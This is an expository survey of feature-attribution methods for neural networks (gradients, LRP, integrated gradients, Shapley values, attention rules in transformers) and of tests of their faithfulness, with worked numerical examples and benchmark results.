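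Averaging doesn't fix a more basic limitation of gradients, which is that they show what would change the score rather than what made it up. Samek and colleagues illustrated this in their 2017 paper with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers, which the network classifies correctly. A gradient heatmap would highlight the flowers, because changing those pixels could uncover more of the bird and raise the score, even though yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster. The researchers had to divide the score among the pixels to find that the network had relied on the red comb and wattle.

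The two can come apart completely. Take a function of one input that levels off:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

If a model's output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat, the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0. A gradient heatmap would therefore assign $x$ no importance, even though $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. This problem, called saturation, could easily occur in a classifier when the input contains more evidence for a class than is needed.

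Sensitivity is still the right measure for some purposes. A loan applicant may care more about what would change their score next time than about what contributed to it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes the same distinction for models of the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that behave chaotically, as the weather does. It recommends decomposition for checking which variables a model relies on, but not for finding where the system itself is unstable.

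### Removing one part at a time

Occlusion replaces one part of the input with a neutral value and records how far the output drops:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without part $i$. In the example, $f(0, 1) = 0$, so removing $x_1$ costs 2, and $f(1, 0) = 1$, so removing $x_2$ costs 1. The drops add up to 3 although the output is only 2, because neither input is charged for the bias.

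Occlusion works on the saturated function, where setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. It fails when either of two inputs is enough to produce the output. For example, $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ equals 1 at (1, 1) and stays at 1 when either input alone is set to 0, so occlusion assigns both inputs zero importance. Similarly, covering one eye in a photograph of a face may not change the output of a face detector that relies heavily on eyes.

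With images, researchers cover patches instead of single pixels. The 2020 review by Samek and colleagues used squares 32 pixels wide, so its heatmaps showed regions more than details. Because a grey square looks unnatural in a photograph, some versions fill the patch with generated background instead. Occlusion works on any model that accepts inputs and returns scores, including a commercial one accessed through a website. But the model has to run again for every patch, which makes occlusion slow. On VGG-16, Samek and colleagues measured 2.4 explanations per second for occlusion, 5.8 for integrated gradients and 204 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

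### Passing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the score at the output and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. The amount that reaches a unit is the unit's relevance. Each unit $k$ passes its relevance $R_k$ to the units below in proportion to what they contributed to its sum:

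$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$. The fractions for each unit $k$ add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer, and the relevances of the pixels add up to the score. This property is called conservation. In practice, programmers add a small number $\epsilon$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which loses a little relevance.

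In the example the unit has a relevance of 2, and the inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its sum. The formula above leaves out the bias, so $x_1$ gets $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2 = \tfrac{4}{3}$ and $x_2$ gets $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = \tfrac{2}{3}$. In the original version by Bach and colleagues, the denominator is the full sum, $2 + 1 - 1 = 2$. Then $x_1$ gets $\tfrac{2}{2} \times 2 = 2$, $x_2$ gets $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 1$, and the remaining −1 goes to the bias. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) treats the bias as an extra unit whose activation is always 1. This unit has no inputs, so its relevance can't be passed back any further, and the relevances of $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone no longer add up to the score. Bach and colleagues also allow the bias's relevance to be divided among the inputs. If each input gets half of the −1, $x_1$ ends up with $\tfrac{3}{2}$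 and $x_2$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

So a single method gives three answers, depending on a detail that the heatmap doesn't show. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the version with the bias in the denominator amounts to multiplying each input by a modified gradient, in which the ratio of a unit's output to its pre-activation sum replaces the slope of its activation function. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are the same, 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't, so in a ReLU network this form of LRP is the gradient times the input and has all of the gradient's noise.

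Practitioners use other rules to avoid this, often different ones in different layers. For example, the LRP-$\gamma$ rule replaces each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma w^{+}$, where $w^{+}$ is $w$ if $w$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This gives extra credit to contributions that raised a unit's sum and makes the heatmap smoother. The result also depends on $\gamma$, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* says users should justify the rule they choose for each layer.

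LRP has nevertheless uncovered real problems. Arras and colleagues recall a classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright tag that appeared on many horse photographs in a standard collection.

### Stopping at the last grid

A heatmap doesn't have to reach the pixels. Grad-CAM stops at a late convolutional layer, usually the last, and uses the grid of activations in each channel. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at grid position $(i, j)$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each channel's grid, which gives one weight per channel, and then adds the grids together using these weights:

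$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Suppose that for the class "rooster" a channel that responds to combs has a weight of 2 and one that responds to leaves has a weight of −1. A position where their activations are 3 and 1 gets $2 \times 3 - 1 = 5$. A position with only leaves gets a negative number, which the method replaces with 0. Software then enlarges the small grid to cover the photograph.

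Grad-CAM usually highlights a smooth patch over one object. The patch is easy to read but coarse, since each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. Grad-CAM combines the two questions from the rooster picture, because its weights measure sensitivity and its activations measure what is present. It doesn't work on the two-input example, which has no grid.

### Following the whole path from a baseline

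The gradient fails on the saturated function because it looks only at the end point, where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed adding up the gradients all the way along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The credit for input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

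and the method is known as integrated gradients. In the two-input example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the function is $\max(0, 3\alpha - 1)$. For the first third of the way the unit is inactive and the gradient is (0, 0). For the other two thirds it is (2, 1). The credits are therefore $2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}$ and $1 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$, which add up to 2.

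For the saturated function at $x = 2$, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The integral is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, which is the whole output.

The result for the two-input example matches LRP without the bias. This always happens with a single unit whose output at the all-zero baseline is 0, because the gradient keeps the same proportions along the line. In a deeper network, units switch on and off along the line, so the proportions change and the two methods give different results.

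A computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, usually 20 to 300. If the credits don't add up to the change in the output, the user needs more points.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose this formula on theoretical grounds. When a heatmap looks wrong, they argued, it's hard to tell whether the method is at fault or the model really does rely on something strange. They therefore began with conditions, or axioms, that a good method ought to meet:

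- Sensitivity: if the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature gets some credit.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Completeness: the credits add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets no credit.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
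- Symmetry: two features that play interchangeable roles, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal credit.

The gradient violates sensitivity on the saturated function, occlusion violates completeness, and LRP violates implementation invariance because it depends on how a network arranges its calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues stated that only methods that follow a path from the baseline to the input meet the other conditions, and that among single paths only the straight line always satisfies symmetry. Others later found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves uniqueness from four corrected sets of axioms.

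The method has also helped find faults in networks. It showed that a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need correctly treated "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer, but also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no answer. In a chemistry network, the method gave several atoms in one molecule identical credit even though they had different neighbours. This led the researchers to a design flaw that prevented the network from properly combining information about atoms and their bonds.

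### Sharing credit like a payout

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. For a model, the players are the inputs. Imagine switching the inputs on one at a time and noting how much each adds to the output. The amount depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all orders. With $n$ inputs it can be written as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

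where $S$ runs over every group of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output with only that group switched on.

The two inputs in the example can be added in two orders. If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and $x_2$ then adds another 1. If $x_2$ comes first, it adds nothing, because $f(0, 1) = 0$, and $x_1$ then adds 2. The averages are $(1 + 2)/2 = \tfrac{3}{2}$ for $x_1$ and $(1 + 0)/2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$ for $x_2$. The version of LRP that shares the bias equally gave the same numbers, but that was a coincidence. For $\max(0, 3x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, it gives (2, 0), while the Shapley values are still (3/2, 1/2).

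Shapley values are the only way of dividing a payout that satisfies completeness (which game theorists call efficiency), symmetry, linearity and the dummy condition. Integrated gradients rests on nearly the same conditions and corresponds to a related method that economists use to share the cost of a project. The two methods can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values average over both orders in which the inputs can be added. Whichever comes first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so each gets 1/2. Axioms can rule out bad methods, but they don't decide between these two reasonable ones, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer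 is "somewhat subjective".

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and there are far too many orders of switching them on to try them all. Many of the partly switched-on images would also look unlike anything in the training data. Practical methods take samples and fit a simple formula to them, an idea that comes from LIME.

LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and finds the weighted sum that best matches the outputs. It minimises

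$$\sum_{\xi} \pi(\xi)\,\big[f(\xi) - v_0 - v_1 \xi_1 - \dots - v_n \xi_n\big]^2$$

where $\xi$ is an altered copy and $\pi(\xi)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. If all the copies lie very close to (1, 1), the fit is perfect and gives the weights 2 and 1, the same as the gradient. Suppose instead that the copies are the four combinations of on and off, with equal importance. The outputs are 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (1, 0), 0 for (0, 1) and 2 for (1, 1). On average the output is 3/2 higher with $x_1$ on than with it off, and 1/2 higher with $x_2$ on, so the weights are 3/2 and 1/2. The fitted formula then predicts 7/4 at (1, 1), where the true output is 2. LIME's answer therefore depends on what counts as nearby, which the user has to decide.

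Kernel SHAP, a widely used version of SHAP, chooses how much each copy counts in the fit so that the resulting weights are Shapley values. In the example, the formula must match the model exactly when both inputs are off and when both are on, so the two weights must add up to 2. Kernel SHAP then chooses the weights that bring the formula as close as possible to the remaining outputs, 1 and 0, which again gives 3/2 and 1/2.

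SHAP also needs a definition of what it means for an input to be off. One definition sets the input to zero, as above. Another takes the average output over all the data in which the known inputs have their actual values, which makes the answer depend on the data as well as on the model. Suppose that a model with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ computes $2x_1$, and that in the data the inputs are both 0 half of the time and both 1 the other half. The average output is 1. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output to 2, just as learning that $x_1 = 1$ does, so each input gets 1/2, half of the credit, even though the model never uses $x_2$. This may be acceptable to someone studying the data, but it would mislead anyone checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden attribute.

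### Compared with what?

The credit each input receives depends on the baseline. In the two-input example, integrated gradients gives (4/3, 2/3) with the baseline (0, 0). With the baseline (1, 0), only $x_2$ differs from the input, the output rises from 1 to 2, and the credits are (0, 1). With the baseline (0, 1), they are (2, 0). All three results correctly describe the same prediction, but each compares it with a different baseline. Similarly, an explanation of a refused loan will list different factors depending on whether it compares the applicant with an average customer or with someone who was only just accepted.

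The usual baseline for images is black. Integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so a black pixel in the photograph gets no credit, even if the network recognised a zebra by its black stripes. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no information. A low score alone isn't enough. A photograph of a microscope with small, carefully chosen changes may score zero for "elephant", but if it were the baseline, the heatmap would partly show those changes. An image of random noise would also meet both conditions, though black gives cleaner edges. For text, they replace each word's numbers with zeros. No word corresponds to a list of zeros, but training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so zero is a natural limit.

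Methods without an explicit baseline still have the problem. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* classes both LRP and gradient times input as having an implicit baseline. Averaging over several baselines makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but someone still has to choose which baselines to use.

The user must also choose which output to explain. The 2020 review by Samek and colleagues shows a photograph containing a passenger car and a locomotive. When LRP explains the raw score for "passenger car", both vehicles get positive credit. When it explains how much more likely that class is than the others, the locomotive gets negative credit because it is evidence for another class. Similarly, the loan applicant could ask why they got their score, or why they were refused instead of accepted.

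### Attribution in transformers

In a language model, attribution methods usually add up the credit across the numbers that represent each token, which gives one value per token. Methods that use only gradients need no further changes. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers who study the internals of language models reinvented gradient times input under the name attribution patching. The language-model version of occlusion is leave-one-out, which masks one token at a time.

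LRP needs new rules for attention, because attention multiplies a token's information (its value) by the proportion in which the network includes it, and both depend on the text. For example, a value of 4 and a proportion of 0.5 contribute 2 to a sum. One rule treats the proportion as fixed and assigns all the relevance to the value. Arras and colleagues had already defended this approach in 2019 for the gates of LSTMs, an older kind of language network. AttnLRP, a method from 2024, assigns half the relevance to each and passes the proportion's half on to the tokens that determined the proportion.

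Neither rule works best on every model. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested them on about 29,000 sentences where a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They used each method to explain the difference between the two verbs' scores, and counted it as successful if the verb's subject was among the two tokens with the most credit. On a small Llama 3 model, AttnLRP succeeded in 88% of cases, the fixed-proportion rule in 69% and gradient times input in 37%, against 24% for random guesses. On the smallest GPT-2 model, the fixed-proportion rule did better than AttnLRP, with 74% against 71%, and another decomposition method, ALTI-Logit, beat both with 87%. The researchers could not explain why. The test also assumes that a model which picks the right verb does so by using the subject, which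 may not be true.

The half-and-half rule breaks implementation invariance, because its credits can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs, even when the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, where the inputs are 2, 3 and 4 and the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)$ first, the rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the pair, so the credits are (6, 6, 12). If it computes $(x_2 x_3)$ first, the credits are (12, 6, 6). Integrated gradients from zero gives 8 to each input in both cases.

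You et al. then compared several methods with leave-one-out on BERT, an earlier transformer, using short excerpts from film reviews. The correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for the fixed-proportion rule, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On longer reviews the two LRP rules were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. These figures measure agreement with one definition of importance. Long reviews contain many words that repeat each other, and leave-one-out gives these words little credit for the same reason that occlusion gave none to two inputs that were each sufficient alone.

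Word order is another source of missing credit. Attention by itself ignores order, so designers supply each token's position separately, in some models by adding a second list of numbers to the token's own. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier versions of LRP assigned no relevance to position, which breaks conservation. Their method splits the relevance in proportion, so if a token contributes 3 to a number and its position contributes 1, the position gets a quarter of the relevance. Llama models instead rotate some of the numbers in every layer by an angle that depends on position. For these models, the method adds the relevance from each layer's rotation to the token's total. Bakish and colleagues report better results than AttnLRP on both text and images.

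Writing new rules for every network design takes a lot of work. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for elementary operations instead of whole layers, so any network built from those operations can use them. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sends back a vector representing the correct next token, rather than a share of the score, and works out at each layer what would have contributed to it. On a Llama model with eight billion weights, it outperformed integrated gradients and several attention-based methods in tests that remove the highest-ranked tokens and measure how much the model's answer changes.

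## Do heatmaps describe the model they claim to explain?

A heatmap that highlights a rooster's comb looks right to a person, but the network may have relied on something else. Checking this is difficult because there is usually no independent way to know which pixels the network relied on.

### Deleting the highest-ranked pixels

The usual test is to delete the pixels a heatmap ranks highest and measure how far the class score falls. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly. Samek and colleagues used this test in 2017 to compare gradient heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on 5,040 ImageNet photographs, with GoogLeNet as the classifier. They replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, one at a time, starting with the patch the heatmap ranked highest. The score fell much faster when LRP chose the patches. LRP also did better on 4,154 newsgroup posts,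 where the researchers deleted words and measured the classifier's accuracy. The test may be a little unfair to gradient heatmaps, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and replacing a whole patch is a large change.

Researchers now often summarise the test with two curves. For the deletion curve, they remove pixels in order of importance and plot the score. For the insertion curve, they start from a baseline image and restore the pixels in the same order. A good heatmap has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, neither curve requires labels for the correct pixels, but both depend on what fills the gaps. If the test fills deleted pixels with black, deleting a zebra's black stripes changes nothing, and a correct heatmap gets a bad result. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds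 that the choice of filling strongly affects which attribution method ranks best. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still uses the curves, subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single measure of faithfulness, but notes that such measures can be sensitive to their settings.

Some related measures are easy to game. Average Drop multiplies the image by the heatmap, which darkens the areas the heatmap ranks low, and then measures how much confidence the network loses. A heatmap that marks every pixel as fully important leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score. A composite measure, ADCC, is meant to prevent this by also giving better scores to heatmaps that highlight less. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) gamed both measures with a map that had the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. On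 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this meaningless map scored about as well as real heatmaps.

### Retraining on the damaged images

A more basic objection to deletion tests is that a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange, and not because the network has lost information it needs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the first network had failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

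Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute a heatmap for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and train five networks from scratch on the result. The more accuracy falls, the better the heatmaps were at finding informative pixels. A small artificial dataset shows why retraining matters. Only four of its 16 features were informative, and the researchers ranked those four last, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

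On three large collections of photographs, removing the pixels chosen by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation hurt accuracy less than removing random pixels. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU. None of the three methods did better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad also did no better than random, but two of its variants did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Squaring without averaging made the basic methods only slightly better than random, so squaring alone doesn't explain the improvement, and Hooker and colleagues left the cause as an open question.

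They did notice that the two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so if a method removes half the pixels of a beak, a new network can learn to recognise beaks from the other half.

It also points to ROAR's main weakness, which is that the test examines new networks rather than the one that produced the heatmaps. Suppose two inputs are exact copies of each other and the original network uses only the first. A faithful explanation attributes the output entirely to the first input. But after the researchers remove that input, the new network uses the copy, accuracy doesn't fall, and the faithful explanation looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and test several levels of removal, so that a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal a group of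 redundant inputs. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that later studies also criticised filling the gaps with a fixed value, since the new network could recognise a bird from the shape of the grey hole left by removing it. ROAR is therefore good evidence about which inputs in a dataset carry information, but weaker evidence about which of them a particular network uses.

### Scrambling the network

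Another approach is to change the network instead of the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. The second shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the heatmaps barely differ, they cannot be explaining what the network learned.

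| Method | Result of the two tests |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes: heatmaps change substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Passes |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails: no change in the weight test, and still plausible heatmaps after training on shuffled labels |
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation) | Fails |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Mixed: the signs change, but the picture looks much the same |

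The mixed results come from multiplying by the input. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are zero, so their heatmap values are zero whatever the network's weights are. The digit therefore remains visible even if the values on it are random. In the ImageNet test, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. The correlation between the old and new heatmaps fell to about zero almost immediately when the researchers kept the signs of the heatmap values, but not when they ignored them, as many heatmap displays do.

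A heatmap can trace the outlines of objects even if the network is random. Adebayo and colleagues explained why for a network with a single convolutional layer, which applies one 3 by 3 filter across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform area such as sky, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too, but at an edge the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it. This happens even with a random filter, yet a person who sees the outline of a bird may conclude that the network has found the bird.

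Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the outcome depends on the task. When an image contains a single digit on a black background, the correct heatmap highlights the digit, and a random network's heatmap may do the same because there is nothing else to highlight. The similarity would then be due to the images rather than a fault in the method. They designed tasks in which the correct heatmap should look different from a random network's. In one, each image showed an object from one group beside an object from another, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from the first group determined the label. A random network's heatmaps covered both objects. After training, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso.

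So guided backpropagation does respond to the network in some cases. But for an ordinary photograph of one centred object, its heatmap still does not show whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also rely mostly on example heatmaps, the kind of evidence Adebayo and colleagues warned about, but they are right that the weight test can be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. The gradient passes it, although ROAR placed the gradient below random guessing. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does.

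### A theorem about credit

Even a heatmap that depends on the network can mislead people about what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete, as before, if the credits add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average over several baselines). It is linear, in their sense, if each input gets the credit it would get from its own function alone whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input.

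An example with one input shows the problem. Let $x$ be a loan applicant's income on some scale, with a baseline of 0, and suppose the applicant is at $x = 1$. Compare two models:

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 4x & \text{if } x \le \tfrac12 \\ 3 - 2x & \text{if } x > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so any complete method must give income a credit of 1 in both. Yet a small rise in income raises the applicant's score under $f_A$ and lowers it under $f_B$. Someone who sees only the credit can't tell which model produced it. If the output instead rises to a peak and returns to 0 at $x = 1$, income gets no credit, even though the output there is sensitive to it. Linearity extends the example to models that add up functions of many inputs.

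The general theorem has two assumptions. The baseline must lie outside the range of values the user is asking about, as a black image does for almost any photograph. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. If both assumptions hold, then for any credit and any behaviour near the input, some model in the family has both.

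Suppose the user tries to work out from the credits whether more income would help. Let specificity be the probability of answering "yes" when it would, and sensitivity the probability of answering "no" when it wouldn't, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the credits and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The same holds for whether a model is sensitive to an input at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results, an inference that doesn't hold in general.

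This is a worst-case result, like the theorem on feature visualisation by Geirhos and colleagues, and training might rarely produce a model like $f_B$. The researchers therefore tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded the network's response, and checked whether the credits would have predicted it. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result is less alarming because the test changed single pixels, and few people use a heatmap to find out what one pixel does.

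The theorem leaves several things possible. The credits are still a correct division of the difference from the baseline. If the model is a plain weighted sum, they also predict the effect of changes. The gradient reliably detects sensitivity to small enough changes in any model that has a gradient at that point. For larger changes, the user can simply run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in one input, and the user wants to know whether it moves by at least $\varepsilon$ when that input moves by up to $\delta$. With $n$ random trials, there is a test that never gives a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

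$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 trials for a probability above 90%.

Correlated inputs cause a separate problem, even in simple models. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, training can produce equally accurate models that rely on different ones. A ranking that must place one input above the other and be faithful to each model will then change from one training run to the next. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for a single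 group of correlated inputs, and shows that crediting groups of inputs instead of individual ones can avoid the problem.

### Manipulation and disagreement

The owner of a model can exploit the same freedom deliberately. Suppose a lender scores applicants with $f_A(x) = x$, where $x$ is income, and no real applicant has an income below ½. The lender replaces the model with one that gives $1 - x$ below ½ and $x$ above it. No applicant's score changes, but the output at the baseline is now 1, so integrated gradients attributes none of the score to income for an applicant at $x = 1$. An auditor who looked only at the attributions would conclude that income had not affected that applicant's score.

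Heatmaps can also change when an input's units change, even if the network's output stays the same. In the two-input network from the previous section, $\max(0, 2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, gradient times input gives (2, 1) at the point (1, 1). Now add 1 to every value of $x_2$, much as converting Celsius to kelvin adds a constant, and lower the bias to −2 to compensate. The network gives the same output for every case, but the point is now (1, 2) and the credits are (2, 2). Adebayo and colleagues cite Ghorbani et al. and Kindermans et al., who showed that heatmaps can be manipulated in unintended ways.

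Even if nobody interferes, different methods often contradict each other on the same model. Researchers call this the disagreement problem (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025, *XAI-Units*). Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods answer different questions, but a company that has to explain its decisions could choose whichever answer looks best. There is also no agreed way to decide between the methods. A review cited in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) counted more than 400 measures of explanation quality.

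### Networks with a known answer

One way to settle such disputes is to test the methods on models whose workings are already known. Lee and colleagues set the weights of small networks by hand to give each one a single, known behaviour. When a network only added up its inputs, every method was exact or nearly exact. In another network, some inputs cancelled others, just as a normal temperature stops being reassuring if the patient has recently taken a drug that lowers fever. The mean squared error for that network was 0.055 for Shapley values estimated by sampling, 0.175 for integrated gradients and 0.470 for Kernel SHAP. Integrated gradients lost accuracy because the cancelling inputs pushed hidden units to zero, where the gradient vanishes.

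The benchmark also revealed a bug in Captum, a popular programming library. Its version of DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, applied a correction at the wrong stage, which made DeepLIFT appear to give large credit to inputs that had no effect on the prediction. When the researchers applied the correction at the right stage, the error fell from 62.9 to zero.

Lee and colleagues trained a small Llama language model to give a fixed response whenever the prompt contained a certain trigger word. A faithful method should give the trigger word most of the credit. Removing one token at a time gave it all the credit, sampled Shapley values 67%, LIME 37%, Kernel SHAP 14% and integrated gradients only 4%. The researchers suggest that integrated gradients fails because the straight line between two tokens passes through points that are not tokens. The test suits the removal method because the training made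 the response depend on whether the word was there. With a version of the model that followed the trigger less reliably, no method gave the word more than 8%.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues took their correct answers from trained networks instead. They built on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds made of parts such as beaks, wings and tails. A part's importance is how far the network's output drops when that part is removed. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing one does not produce an unusual image, which avoids the main objection to ordinary deletion tests. The researchers turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and also tested a network on tables with three numerical inputs. In the table below, similarity is the overlap between the credits and the correct answer, where 1 is perfect. AUC measures how well the credits separate important pixels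 from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, AUC | Tables, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

On the silhouettes, LIME is the worst of the four methods by one measure and the best by the other. It separates the bird from the background because it first divides the image into regions, but it then divides the credit badly among the bird's parts. The gradient scores 0.98 on the tables, but the correct answer there was itself almost a gradient, since the researchers lowered each input by one hundredth of its range and recorded the change in output. Any known answer depends on how it is defined, and methods that measure the same thing will score well.

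Other benchmarks take the correct answer from the formula that generated the data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) does this for tables with 20 inputs, and *xaitimesynth* (2026) plants a distinctive pattern at a known place in a series of measurements. *xaitimesynth* acknowledges the common criticism that a trained network may not have learned the pattern its designers intended. The benchmark would then give a lower score to a method that accurately showed what the network had learned.

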